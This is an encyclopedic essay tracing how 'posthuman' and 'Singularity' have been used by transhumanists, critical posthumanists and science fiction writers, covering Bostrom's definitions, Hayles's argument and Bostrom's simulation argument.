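# The posthuman and the Singularity: what futurists have meant by the two words

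## Where do the words "posthuman" and "Singularity" come from?

Futurists use the words "posthuman" and "Singularity" to describe the long-term future of humanity. "Posthuman" describes beings, or a whole civilisation, far beyond present human limits. "Singularity" refers to a coming break in history, which many writers now link to machines more intelligent than people. Both words took on their futurist meanings largely among transhumanists, members of a small movement that hopes to improve the human condition through technology. But both words originated outside the movement, and people outside it have always used them too.

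Two people can therefore mean different things by either word. To a transhumanist, the posthuman is a possible future being whose capacities technology has raised far above those of anyone alive. A literary scholar may well mean that the old picture of "Man" as unique and sharply divided from animals and machines no longer holds, and perhaps never did. On this view, nobody needs an implant to be posthuman. This second tradition is often called critical posthumanism, and Literariness' *Posthumanist Criticism* (2018), a chapter from a Routledge companion to literature and science, is a good short account of it. The theorist Donna Haraway, whose 1985 manifesto about cyborgs did much to start the tradition, later told an interviewer that she had stopped using the word, partly because people keen on "transhumanist technoenhancement" could appropriate it too easily.

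People have also meant different things by "Singularity". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, observed that the word had stood for the general idea that accelerating change would lead to some kind of discontinuity. By the time he wrote, people often meant the narrower prediction that self-improving artificial intelligence would bring radical changes within a very short time. Some add that nobody can know what comes afterwards. But the speed of a change doesn't determine whether it can be predicted, and Bostrom (2003), in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, had already pointed out that the claim of unpredictability needs its own argument.

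### The transhumanists

The FAQ, the movement's own handbook, opens with a formal two-part definition. First, transhumanism is a movement in thought and culture whose members believe in the "possibility and desirability of fundamentally improving the human condition" through reason. They want to do this mainly by making widely available technologies that would eliminate ageing and greatly enhance people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. Second, transhumanism is the study of what such technologies would lead to, including their dangers and ethical problems.

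"Possibility and desirability" are separate claims. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political theorist Francis Fukuyama roughly accepted the possibility but not the desirability. He thought biotechnology might well alter human nature, and he wanted strict regulation for that reason.

The word "transhumanism" is older than the movement. According to Bostrom, it appears to come from the biologist Julian Huxley, who proposed it in a 1957 book as a name for the belief that the human species could transcend itself. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of transhumanism* lists an earlier source, a 1940 paper by W. D. Lighthall. Huxley defined the word as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", but later transhumanists went further. Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?* quotes Max More, who wrote the first definition in the modern sense, as speaking in 1990 of continuing the evolution of intelligent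 life "beyond its currently human form".

More helped organize the movement. In 1988 he and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine, and in 1992 they founded the Extropy Institute in California. The word "extropy" was coined as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. The Extropians had a clear libertarian streak at first, and their principles included "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism". They held conferences, but Bostrom thought their email list probably mattered more, because many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. He thought the quality of the postings varied, "putting it mildly", but that the best were well ahead of anything in print. Bostrom took part in much of what he describes, so he is not a detached witness.

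Early in 1998 Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded a second body, the World Transhumanist Association. They wanted an organisation that was open to transhumanists of all political views and that academics could respect. Critics had found the earlier gatherings a little cultish. The association's founding documents were a short Declaration and the first version of the FAQ, and more than fifty people commented on drafts of the FAQ. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries.

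Some of the vocabulary developed among people who belonged to both groups. In July 1998, Bostrom posted draft answers to the questions "What is transhumanism?" and "What is a posthuman?" to the Extropians' email list and invited everyone to improve them (*FAQ*, Bostrom 1998). He assumed that anyone could reuse whatever people posted. The standard definitions are therefore partly the work of a group writing by email. Bostrom's draft called transhumanism a "philosophy" that advocates using technology to overcome biological limits. Five years later, the formal definition called it both a movement and a field of study, and included technology's dangers as well as its promises.

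### How "transhuman" became the middle term

Transhumanists place the transhuman between the human and the posthuman. Bostrom traced the term "transhuman" to the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who used it as shorthand for "transitional human". Esfandiary was an early professor of future studies at the New School for Social Research in New York, and he gathered a circle of optimists called the UpWingers. He later changed his name to FM-2030 because, according to the website Critical Posthumanism, he hoped to celebrate his hundredth birthday in that year.

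FM-2030 used "transhuman" to describe people who were already alive. In *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989) he listed the signs of being one: prostheses, plastic surgery, heavy use of telecommunications, a globetrotting life, androgyny, in vitro fertilisation, the absence of religious belief, and the rejection of traditional family values. He considered someone with enough of these signs an evolutionary link to the posthuman era.

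Bostrom criticized the list, writing that nobody had ever satisfactorily explained why cosmetic surgery, frequent flying or a dislike of family values should put a person any closer to posthumanity than anyone else. His objection seems right, because most items on the list are matters of taste or circumstance, and none makes a person's basic capacities much greater than other people's.

The FAQ keeps the idea of a transhuman as an intermediary form between the human and the posthuman, but drops the lifestyle. This leaves the term rather empty, because it now depends entirely on where the posthuman begins. Bostrom considered a question like whether people with vaccines and smartphones are already transhuman, and answered that the concept is too vague to settle it. He was firmer that a transhumanist is a person who advocates transhumanism and need not claim to be transhuman, a point reporters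 often got wrong.

### The first posthumans

"Posthuman" has a longer history. One scholar claimed to have found it in Thomas Blount's *Glossographia*, a dictionary of 1656, but according to the Literariness chapter, Blount's word was "posthumian", which meant only "following" or "to come". The earliest use in the chapter is from 1888, in Helena Blavatsky's *The Secret Doctrine*, a treatise of theosophy (an occult religious movement that she helped to found). Blavatsky called mammals such as dogs and horses "post-Human" because she believed they had appeared after man, descended from prototypes that early man had "shed".

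According to NYU Press' *Posthuman*, the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s first example of "posthuman" comes from a discussion of eugenics in Maurice Parmelee's *Poverty and Social Progress* (1916). In the passage, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes in its entry for the adjective, Parmelee imagined an animal "no longer human, or for that matter mammalian", and doubted that even such a creature could run an economy without some formal organisation. His use is closer to the modern sense, although he raised the idea mainly to make a point about institutions.

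Alloun (2025) thinks H. P. Lovecraft's story *The Shadow Out of Time* (1936) is probably the first literary work to contain the word "posthuman". In it, a "post-human beetle race" inherits the Earth. The beetles are not descended from humans, and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction puts the quotation in square brackets, with a note that it refers to a species arising after humanity's extinction. The dictionary's first example of the word applied to an improved offshoot of human beings is from 1952, when P. Schuyler Miller, a reviewer for *Astounding Science Fiction*, used it to describe the telepaths in A. E. van Vogt's novel *Slan*. The noun follows in 1954, in a story by Daniel Galouye that the dictionary cites in its *posthuman n* entry. The "post-humans" in that story have gone through a metamorphosis and no longer die. Bruce Sterling's novel *Schismatrix* (1985) has a "posthuman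 solar system" of rival factions.

These dates are provisional, since the dictionary's editors still ask readers for earlier examples and the Literariness chapter does not try to find an absolute origin. But the change in meaning is fairly clear. The oldest uses cover whatever comes after humans, while the later ones depend on ability and descent. When Bostrom warned in the FAQ that the word does not cover "just anything that happens to come after the human era", he in effect excluded both Blavatsky's mammals and Lovecraft's beetles.

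### A conversation with John von Neumann

The futurist use of "singularity" goes back to one sentence in an obituary of John von Neumann. Von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who helped to lay the foundations of game theory and computing, died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir for the American Mathematical Society, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. Both made it look as though humanity was nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could no longer go on as people knew them.

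Ulam's sentence contains two ideas, an acceleration and a point past which life cannot go on in its familiar form. He hedged both by writing of an "appearance" of approaching such a point. He gave no date and did not say whether he or von Neumann had chosen the word "singularity". The correspondence of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) shows that the same sentence was in the draft Ulam sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957. Ulam apologised for having written in haste, and Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word. The phrasing is therefore Ulam's first version of a remembered conversation, and it would be wrong to quote it as von Neumann's own.

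Ulam's sentence doesn't mention superhuman minds or thinking machines, though von Neumann spent part of his last years on computers and the theory of automata, and Ulam discussed that work elsewhere in the memoir. Ulam also didn't explain why human affairs could not continue, which could mean that technology would transform them or that it would end them. The second reading is plausible, since Ulam also recalled that after the Second World War von Neumann had thought another calamity extremely likely and almost immediate.

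"Singularity" was a working term for Ulam and von Neumann, who were both mathematicians. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function is undefined or grows without limit. The function 1/x has one at zero. It equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it has no value at x = 0. The function e^(1/x) has an *essential* singularity at zero. It grows without limit as x approaches zero from the positive side and approaches 0 from the negative side. If x can be a complex number, the function comes as close as one likes to every possible value within any region around zero, however small. Ulam may have had this in mind, or he may have used "essential" in its everyday sense. A page later he wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", which is a method of extending a function beyond the region where it is first known.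 Such an extension cannot pass through an essential singularity. Ulam did not connect the two remarks, so reading the singularity as the place where forecasting from history fails goes beyond what he wrote.

Many readers now associate the word "singularity" first with black holes. A black hole's singularity lies deep inside it, where the equations of general relativity give infinite curvature. Most physicists take this as a sign that the theory has broken down. The event horizon is the boundary around the singularity, and no light or other signal can escape from within it. Nothing becomes infinite at the horizon, and a traveller falling into a large enough black hole could cross it without noticing. But an observer outside cannot see past it, so the futurist claim that people cannot see beyond a certain date resembles the horizon rather than the singularity.

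Superhuman minds became part of the idea later, through the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument about machines that design better machines and the 1993 essay in which the novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the word "Singularity". In the FAQ, Bostrom listed Ulam's report among the "earlier intimations of the same idea", which is generous because Ulam's sentence doesn't mention superhuman minds.

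The usual name for such a mind is a superintelligence, which means an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Bostrom distinguished weak superintelligence, a human-like mind running faster, from strong superintelligence, a mind that is qualitatively better. Speeding up a dog's brain, for example, would not give it a human intellect. He allowed that the distinction might blur, because a person who never made mistakes or died, and who had enough scrap paper, could in principle carry out any computation that a computer can.

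One proposed route to weak superintelligence is uploading, the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. The procedure is still hypothetical. Technicians would scan a particular brain in fine detail, perhaps slice by slice under a microscope. They would use the scan to reconstruct its network of neurons, add models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the whole structure on a powerful computer. If this worked, the original memories and personality would exist as software, with a robot body or a virtual one. Transhumanists disagree about whether the original person would have survived. To an upload running a thousand times faster than a brain, the outside world would seem slowed down by the same factor. Such an upload would be a weak superintelligence, and with further enhancement it could be a posthuman too.

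## What is a posthuman?

The usual transhumanist definition comes from the FAQ, where Bostrom described posthumans as possible future beings whose basic capacities exceed those of present humans so radically that they are "no longer unambiguously human by our current standards". He didn't say which capacities are basic or how large the excess must be, so the test has to be whether it would leave people today at least unsure whether to call the being human.

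He writes that many transhumanists want intellects as far above any current genius as humans are above other primates. They also want bodies that resist disease and ageing, control over their own moods and desires, and states of consciousness that no current brain can reach. A pill that improved someone's memory by a tenth would fall far short of this.

Bostrom thought a posthuman could be an artificial intelligence built from scratch, an enhanced upload, or a biological human after many smaller changes that add up to a profound one. The upload would need enhancing because a copy of an ordinary mind, running at normal speed, would be no more intelligent than the original. Bostrom noted in *Transhumanist Values* (2003) that even an unenhanced upload could keep back-up copies of itself and travel as information at the speed of light. The biological route would probably involve either redesigning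 the body with molecular nanotechnology, a hoped-for way of building things atom by atom, or combining genetic engineering, drugs, anti-ageing therapies, neural interfaces, wearable computers and mental techniques.

"Posthuman" names a kind of being, not a period. In the FAQ, Bostrom ruled out using the word for whatever merely comes after the human era, and warned that it has nothing to do with "posthumous" and does not imply that no humans remain. He also discussed whether posthumans would threaten people who aren't augmented, a question that only makes sense if both exist at once.

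He was much less confident about what posthumans would be like, and expected detailed speculation to fail. They might, for instance, share memories directly, making the boundaries between their minds less sharp than those between people's minds, and it could then be unclear how many posthumans there were.

### Bostrom's narrower definition

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), a paper he first circulated in 2006, Bostrom replaced the appeal to "current standards" with a benchmark. A posthuman is a being with at least one posthuman capacity. That means a "general central capacity" far above the maximum that any current human being can attain without new technology. He listed three such capacities:

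- healthspan, the capacity to remain fully healthy, active and productive in mind and body;
- cognition, which covers memory, reasoning and attention, and also special faculties such as understanding music, humour or mathematics;
- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and to respond to people and situations with appropriate feeling.

A being is posthuman if at least one of the three capacities is much greater in it than the highest level any current human can reach without new technology.

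This differs from the FAQ's definition in several ways. The comparison is with the human maximum, so a being as clever as the cleverest person alive doesn't qualify. Exceeding that maximum in one capacity is enough. Bostrom also dropped the condition that the being's humanity must be in doubt, so someone could be both posthuman and plainly human, which the FAQ's wording rules out.

Bostrom illustrated the change with a story in the second person. Your knee stops hurting, your concentration improves, and instead of watching four hours of television a day, you play in a jazz band and work on a novel. At this stage, he wrote, you are still within the natural human range. By your 170th birthday, you have invented new art forms, and you talk with your friends in a language that can express thoughts no unaugmented human could have. You are now posthuman, but neither the story nor the symbol ≫ shows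 at what point you became so.

Posthuman emotion is harder to define than posthuman health, because more healthy years are an improvement but stronger feelings aren't always better. A tremendous capacity for rage wouldn't make a being posthuman in Bostrom's sense. He admitted the difficulty and settled on a level of emotion "much more excellent" than any current human could achieve unaided. People who disagree about what makes a character excellent will therefore disagree about who is posthuman. This definition suited Bostrom, who was arguing that some posthuman lives would be very good and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people. It is less suitable for describing future beings without judging them.

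In *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis* (2011), the philosopher David Roden deliberately used a neutral idea of technical "alteration" in place of enhancement. His thesis is that the "wide descendants" of current humans could cease to be human because of a history of such alteration. In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), he asked which "humanity" the posthuman is supposed to come after, and whether the idea requires a human essence. He answered by defining a posthuman by its independence, as something that began within the human world of people, institutions and tools, or descends from something that did, and now acts outside it. A posthuman could be stupider or more miserable than a human.

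### Three test cases

Under the 2008 definition, a woman of thirty is posthuman if she takes a treatment that will keep her fully healthy until she is three hundred, even if her intelligence stays ordinary. Bostrom took 70 as his reference point for healthspan because some people already remain healthy, active and productive until then. He also considered Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122, but did not credit her with a 122-year healthspan because she had clearly lost vigour since her twenties. Three hundred years is more than four times 70 and about two and a half times 122. The woman already qualifies at thirty because a healthspan is a capacity, which she has whether or not she lives to use it. It is much harder to say whether someone who would stay healthy until 110 is posthuman.

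This woman seems to me a clear posthuman under the later definition, but at most a borderline case under the FAQ's. Bostrom wrote in the FAQ that an indefinitely long, healthy and active life would probably take anyone to posthumanity, provided they go on accumulating "memories, skills, and intelligence". Her intelligence doesn't grow, and with an ordinary memory she would presumably forget much of her first century. Her neighbours would think of her as an extraordinarily old woman. One could object that ageing is part of what we now mean by a human life, so anyone who escapes it for centuries is no longer unambiguously human. The objection can't be settled, because Bostrom never said which of our standards count.

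The definitions differ on whether an AI that is neither an upload nor an altered person can be posthuman. The FAQ explicitly includes "completely synthetic artificial intelligences", provided their capacities are great enough. A reader might well have excluded them otherwise, since a machine that was never human can't be "no longer" human. The 2008 definition covers any "being" with a posthuman level of cognition, whatever its ancestry. But in *Transhumanist Values*, published in the same year as the FAQ, Bostrom described a posthuman as "a radically enhanced human", which leaves out an AI built from scratch.

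Science fiction writers have been no more consistent. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a line from Ken MacLeod's *The Stone Canal* (1996) about "posthuman and AI" minds, as if these were different things. The dictionary's entry for the noun quotes Neal Asher's *Polity Agent* (2006), in which a character feels sure that the AIs are "the genuine post-humans".

Even if ancestry doesn't matter, it is unclear how to measure a machine's capacities. A pocket calculator far exceeds any human at arithmetic, but arithmetic is not a general capacity. A system might surpass everyone in memory and deduction but be very bad at jokes. Bostrom counted all of these as cognition and gave no rule for weighing them. Some of his examples, such as appreciating music, may require experience as well as skill. If they don't, a machine that feels nothing could be posthuman through its reasoning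 alone, because the definition requires only one of the three capacities.

The remaining case is a man alive today who has a pacemaker and a cochlear implant and relies on an AI assistant to translate, calculate and check his reasoning. The implants restore ordinary functions and leave him well within the human range. The assistant is harder to classify, partly because of the word "new" in the 2008 definition. If "new" means new since Bostrom wrote, the man should be compared with the best minds of 2008 working without such a system, and at some tasks he and his assistant would far outperform them. If the baseline moves forward with each generation, he is compared with people who also have assistants, and he has no advantage.

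The capacity also may not be the man's own. Without the assistant, his reasoning is what it always was, which suggests that he isn't posthuman and merely has a powerful tool. I think this is the natural reading of both definitions. But one could say the same of someone whose neural interface has been switched off, and Bostrom counted neural interfaces and even wearable computers among the means of becoming posthuman. He didn't specify in either definition where a person stops and the equipment begins.

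### Critical posthumanism

Critical posthumanists have made that boundary one of their main subjects. They also question the boundaries between humans and other animals, and between people whom philosophers have treated as fully human and people whom they haven't. The "post" in their name applies to humanism as much as to the human being.

The literary theorist Ihab Hassan wrote about the idea early on, in his 1976 keynote address "Prometheus as Performer: Toward a Posthumanist Culture?" The Georgia Review printed it in its Winter 1977 issue, according to *Ihab Hassan*, the journal's list of his work. Ferrando (2013), in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms*, dated the first appearance of both "posthuman" and "posthumanism" in postmodern literature to this essay. Hassan suggested that "five hundred years of humanism may be coming to an end" and that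 something we must "helplessly call" post-humanism would follow. He also thought the human form might be changing radically. Posthumanism and transhumanism were not yet very different, and a year later Hassan published an essay called "Toward a Transhumanized Earth".

Donna Haraway's 1985 manifesto supplied the tradition's best-known figure, the cyborg, a mixture of organism and machine. Haraway used it to attack sharp divisions between human and animal, organism and machine, and the physical and the nonphysical. Ferrando credits Haraway in particular with bringing technology into the posthumanist debate through feminism. The cyborg served a political purpose that didn't require it to be stronger or cleverer than a human.

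Cary Wolfe, in *What Is Posthumanism?* (2010), distinguished his position from transhumanism more explicitly. He rejected the idea of a being that has left its body behind, and he regarded transhumanism as an intensified humanism because transhumanists keep the old ideal of a rational, self-directing individual and want to take it further. Bostrom gives this view some support in the FAQ, where he calls transhumanism an extension of humanism and says it is partly derived from it.

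Rosi Braidotti argues that "Man" has always been a standard by which women, colonised peoples and the natural world ranked as lesser, rather than a neutral name for the species. Susen (2022), in *Reflections on the (Post-)Human Condition*, divides her position into a challenge to humanist assumptions about "the human", a rejection of human supremacy over other species, and a programme for new "critical posthumanities" that combines the two. Braidotti would replace supremacy with equality between species and a "monistic vitalism", roughly the view that all matter is of one kind and has a life of its own. Greater intelligence would not advance this programme if the beings who had it still considered themselves masters of everything else.

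### How Hayles thought we became posthuman

*How We Became Posthuman* (Hayles, 1999) gives the fullest argument that people are already posthuman. N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar, set out to explain how information "lost its body", meaning how scientists and writers came to think of it as separate from any material that carries it.

Hayles begins with Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. If the questioner can't, Turing argued, machines can think. Hayles objects that hiding the bodies reduces intelligence to manipulating symbols before the test begins.

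Claude Shannon's theory of information made a similar separation precise. Shannon measured the information in an event by its improbability. An event with probability p carries −log₂(p) bits, so one with a 90 per cent chance carries about 0.15 bits and one with a 10 per cent chance carries about 3.3. The formula has no term for the medium, whether ink, air or copper wire, or for what the message means. This was sensible for an engineer looking for efficient codes. When a speaker at one of the postwar Macy Conferences on cybernetics raised questions of meaning, Shannon replied that he saw no "close connection" with his own work.

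Others at the conferences applied the idea to people. Warren McCulloch modelled neurons as information processors, and Norbert Wiener wanted a single theory of control and communication for animals, humans and machines. In Hayles's account, their work made humans look like information-processing systems, similar to intelligent machines. Feedback loops could also run from a person into the environment and back, which made the boundary of the self uncertain. Wiener did not want to abolish the idea of the autonomous individual, but Hayles thought his theory helped undermine it.

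In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that uploads a patient's mind to a machine, destroying the brain in the process. The patient wakes up in the machine with the same mind as before. This would work only if a person is a pattern that can move from one material to another. Hayles wrote that Moravec's dream struck her as a nightmare.

From such sources Hayles drew up a posthuman "point of view". People who hold it value informational pattern above the material it appears in. They regard consciousness as a minor late product of evolution that is wrongly believed to be in control, and the body as the first prosthesis we learn to use. Above all, they think human beings can join seamlessly with intelligent machines. This view displaces the older liberal idea of an individual who owns himself, owes nothing to society for his capacities, and has a will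 clearly distinct from everyone else's. On the newer view, wills are not so clearly separated. Hayles found herself saying that her "sleep agent" wanted to rest while her "food agent" wanted to go to the store.

It follows that a biologically unaltered *Homo sapiens* can be posthuman. "People become posthuman because they think they are posthuman," she wrote. This sounds absurd if "posthuman" means a being with superhuman powers, but much less so if it refers to a way of understanding oneself, since people can change that by thinking of themselves differently.

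Hayles did not endorse everything she described. She meant her title to be partly ironic, and thought the changes were incomplete and affected only a small fraction of the world's population. She had little regret for the self-owning individual, whom she associated with domination. She objected that Moravec had kept this individual and discarded the body. She wanted a posthuman who accepts mortality and remains embedded in the material world. She also doubted that humans and machines could ever join seamlessly, because a human body carries an evolutionary history that no machine shares.

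Hayles borrowed from Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation on large ships and concluded that the crew, charts and instruments did the thinking together. On that view, the capacity of the man with the AI assistant belongs to the whole system, and it is a mistake to ask how much of it is really his. But Hutchins also held that people have been building such systems for thousands of years. If so, the assistant hasn't made the man a new kind of being, and what changed in the twentieth century was how people described themselves. Hayles more or less accepts this. In her conclusion, the posthuman marks the end of "a certain conception of the human", which had applied only to people with enough wealth, power and leisure to see themselves that way.

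This is persuasive as history but weaker as an argument against uploading. Hayles is right that information always needs a physical carrier, and that Shannon's formula can't show that a mind would survive a change of carrier. But an upload would also have a carrier, the computer. To rule out uploading, she would have to show that a mind depends on features of a living body that no computer could reproduce, and the history of cybernetics doesn't show that. Bostrom made uploading conditional on a computational view of the mind, which he assumed in *Transhumanist Values* without defending it. Hayles later wrote in *My Mother Was a Computer* that a simple opposition between disembodied information and embodied human life was no longer sufficient.

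### Is the critics' usage a corruption?

In the FAQ, Bostrom complained that some authors write as though people could become posthuman simply by changing how they think of themselves. He called this "a confusion or corruption of the original meaning of the term" and insisted that becoming posthuman takes radical technological changes to brains and bodies. He did not name these authors, but the description fits Hayles, whose book had come out four years earlier.

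The dates partly support him. The reviewer wrote of "post-human" telepaths in 1952, 25 years before Hassan's essay was published, so the idea of a posthuman as an altered and more capable descendant of humans is older than the humanities' use of the word. At least some critics also took the word from fiction. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's examples of the noun include a 1991 article by Lance Olsen about William Gibson's novels.

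But the transhumanists did not invent that meaning either. Hassan published 11 years before the first issue of *Extropy* and 21 years before Bostrom posted his draft definition. If "original" means oldest, the original meaning is Blavatsky's, who applied the word to mammals.

The case for corruption is even weaker for the related words "posthumanist" and "posthumanism". The earliest science fiction example of "posthumanism" in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is from Bruce Sterling's *Schismatrix* in 1985, eight years after Hassan. The word can mean posthuman-ism, a creed about posthumans, which Sterling's characters embrace, or post-humanism, whatever succeeds humanism, which was Hassan's subject. Hassan could have formed his word by adding a prefix to "humanism", without misunderstanding anything in science fiction.

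Transhumanists had not fully settled on their own vocabulary. Kretler's *Re* (1999), an August message to the Extropians' email list, revived an old thread about whether "post-humanism" was the right term. It gave historical examples of "ultra", including Coleridge's "ultra-human beings" of 1818.

Bostrom is right that nobody gains a 300-year healthspan or a better memory by reading cultural theory, but Hayles never claimed otherwise, so the charge of confusion doesn't apply to her. Bostrom seems to have moved some way towards this conclusion. In the 2008 paper he no longer spoke of corruption and noted only that Hayles used a "completely different concept". He even had some sympathy for dropping the word "posthuman", because it so often causes more confusion than clarity.

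Bostrom's and Hayles's definitions reflect a disagreement about the body. Bostrom wrote in the FAQ that our value lies in our aspirations, experiences and ways of living, not in our human shape. He imagined that some posthumans might discard their bodies and live as "information patterns" on vast computer networks, which is close to the future in Hayles's nightmare. A transhumanist who already thinks of himself as such a pattern is posthuman by her test, but by Bostrom's he is still a human who hopes to become posthuman.

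### Sorting the uses

In 2013 Ferrando wrote that "posthuman" had become an "umbrella term", and she tried to separate the movements under it. Some transhumanists see the posthuman as a condition that humans may reach after a transhuman period. Libertarian transhumanists trust the free market to protect the right to enhancement, democratic transhumanists want equal access, and Extropians emphasise perpetual progress and self-transformation. All three groups look mainly to science and technology.

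Ferrando uses "posthumanism" for the critical, cultural and philosophical versions that developed in the 1990s, first among feminist literary critics. Their proponents all aim to stop treating humans as the centre and measure of everything. She also includes "new materialisms", a movement of feminist theorists who thought their colleagues had paid too much attention to language and too little to physical matter.

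Ferrando distinguishes posthumanism from antihumanism. Antihumanists accept the "death of Man" announced by Michel Foucault, by which he meant the end of a particular idea of the human, not of the species. Her posthumanists doubt that anyone can discard humanist habits so completely, and prefer to keep deconstructing them. She also distinguishes metahumanism, a theory of the body as a network of relations, from the "metahumans" of superhero comics. She uses "posthumanities" for both a reformed version of the academic humanities and future generations of beings related to us by evolution.

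The scheme is useful because it doesn't require readers to decide which meaning of "posthuman" is correct. They can ask whether a writer means a future being, a criticism of humanism, or a rejection of it, and that clears up most of the confusion. Ferrando herself prefers posthumanism, and she accuses transhumanists of reducing human possibilities to technical ones while much of the world is still struggling to survive. Bostrom had partly answered the complaint about global hardship in *Transhumanist Values*, where he argued that ideally everyone should have the chance to become posthuman, not just a tiny elite. He did not answer her more basic objection, that transhumanists talk about "the human" in general without asking whom that description has left out.

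Scholars have not settled the matter since. In *The Surprising Convergence of Transhumanism and Posthumanism*, Negro (2025) argues that the two schools have more in common than their separate histories suggest, and complains that few people have examined how they are related. In *The penalty of Adams*, Cirkovic (2026) takes the transhumanist side and objects to lumping transhumanism together with an "Anthropocene antihumanism". He considers some critical theorists' attacks on technology and space settlement destructive.

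Alloun has a different objection to critical posthumanism. He argues that Haraway, Wolfe and Braidotti all define the posthuman against the "Man" of the European Enlightenment, and so keep Europe at the centre of a theory meant to displace it. Readers who grew up with another history of ideas may see little to overcome. He would start from the limits of the human condition, which Buddhist, Confucian, Islamic and Stoic thinkers have all recognised in some form. He defines a posthuman as any species or collective that comes from humans, or stays closely connected to them, and escapes that condition at least in part. This is a more international starting point, but requiring a species or collective has an odd result. The woman who lives for three hundred years would not be posthuman on her own, however far she had escaped the usual limits.

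Critical posthumanists do not necessarily want humans to disappear from the world or from posthumanist theory. *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* (2026), an essay on the theorist Stefan Herbrechter's website, supports the continued "decentring" of the human and opposes any temptation to "make the human great again". But it also says that humans have a special responsibility in the present ecological crisis and should not "argue themselves out of the picture".

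## What is a posthuman civilisation defined to be?

Bostrom also used "posthuman" for whole civilisations, and in that sense he defined it by technology alone. A civilisation is at a "posthuman" stage, he wrote, when it has most of the technologies that "one can currently show" to be compatible with the laws of physics and with the available materials and energy. *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2001), a draft of his paper on the simulation argument, gives this definition, and the version published in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 2003 uses the same words.

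The definition places no requirements on the people themselves. They could have ordinary bodies, intelligence and lifespans, as long as they had the machines. They might even know how to enhance themselves and never do it. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) points out that having a capability doesn't imply that anyone will use it.

The word "currently" ties the definition to present knowledge because Bostrom wanted a lower limit on what such a civilisation could do. Physics is incomplete, so nobody can be confident how powerful a computer could be, but engineers can already design some very powerful ones on paper. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of molecular nanotechnology, had outlined a computer the size of a sugar cube, excluding cooling and power supply, that would carry out 10^21 instructions per second. He called this work "theoretical applied science", the study of systems that nobody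 can build yet but whose properties follow from known physics. The lower limit would still hold if new physics allowed better machines.

The word "currently" is ambiguous in much the same way as "new" in the 2008 definition of a posthuman being. If it refers to 2003, the standard is fixed. If it refers to the reader's own time, the standard rises whenever theorists show that something else is possible, and a civilisation could stop being posthuman without losing any technology. The first reading is enough for Bostrom's argument.

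"Most" is vaguer still, because nobody has a list of possible technologies or a rule for counting them. In practice, the only capability that matters is simulation. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, admitted that they used "posthuman stage" loosely, for a state in which people have developed the technologies already known to be feasible, "in particular powerful simulation technologies". Elsewhere in the paper they simply called a civilisation posthuman once it could simulate its ancestors.

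The definition also sets no date. Bostrom noted that several authors expected the necessary technology within a few decades, but said his argument would work equally well if it took hundreds of thousands of years.

### The simulation argument

Bostrom's argument is about what he called ancestor-simulations. In these, a computer runs the entire mental history of a civilisation, simulating each person's brain in enough detail for that person to be conscious. He assumed that this is possible in principle, on the grounds that consciousness depends on the right computational structure and not on carbon-based neurons. Many philosophers of mind, though not all, accept some version of that assumption.

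He then estimated the cost. Hans Moravec had worked out how much computing it takes to reproduce a well-understood piece of the retina, and scaled this up to about 10^14 operations per second for a whole brain. Bostrom's own estimate, from the number of synapses and how often they fire, was 10^16 to 10^17. In the 2003 paper he put the whole mental history of humanity at roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations. (The draft had said 10^32 to 10^35.)

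A rough check gives a slightly higher figure. A hundred billion people living fifty years each, at about thirty million seconds a year, have lived a total of about 1.5 × 10^20 seconds. Multiplying by 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second gives about 10^34 to 10^37 operations. A factor of ten is unimportant here, because Bostrom used the programmer Robert Bradbury's estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations per second. Such a machine could perform 10^36 operations in a millionth of a second.

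These figures leave out the simulated world around the brains. Bostrom thought simulating it would add little, because the simulators would only need to prevent people from noticing anything wrong. They could leave out the inside of the Earth, represent distant galaxies very crudely, and fill in the view through an electron microscope when someone looked. If a person noticed an error, the simulators could edit that person's memory or rerun the last few seconds. In 2025 F. Vazza argued from astrophysics that it is nearly impossible for us to be living in a simulation. Bostrom replied in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025) that such criticism assumes a complete simulation of the universe, which his argument never required.

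The next step is to compare the numbers of simulated and unsimulated people. Suppose there are C civilisations that reach roughly our level of technology, and that each contains H people before any posthuman stage. Then C × H people live unsimulated lives. If a fraction f of the civilisations reach the posthuman stage, and each of those runs N ancestor-simulations on average, there are f × C × N × H simulated people. C and H cancel when we divide the simulated people by everyone, leaving:

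simulated fraction = fN / (fN + 1)

With f = 0.01 and N = 1,000, fN is 10, and the fraction is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Out of a hundred civilisations, one reaches the posthuman stage and simulates its history a thousand times. That makes a hundred real histories and a thousand simulated ones, so most people are simulated even though nearly all civilisations never become posthuman.

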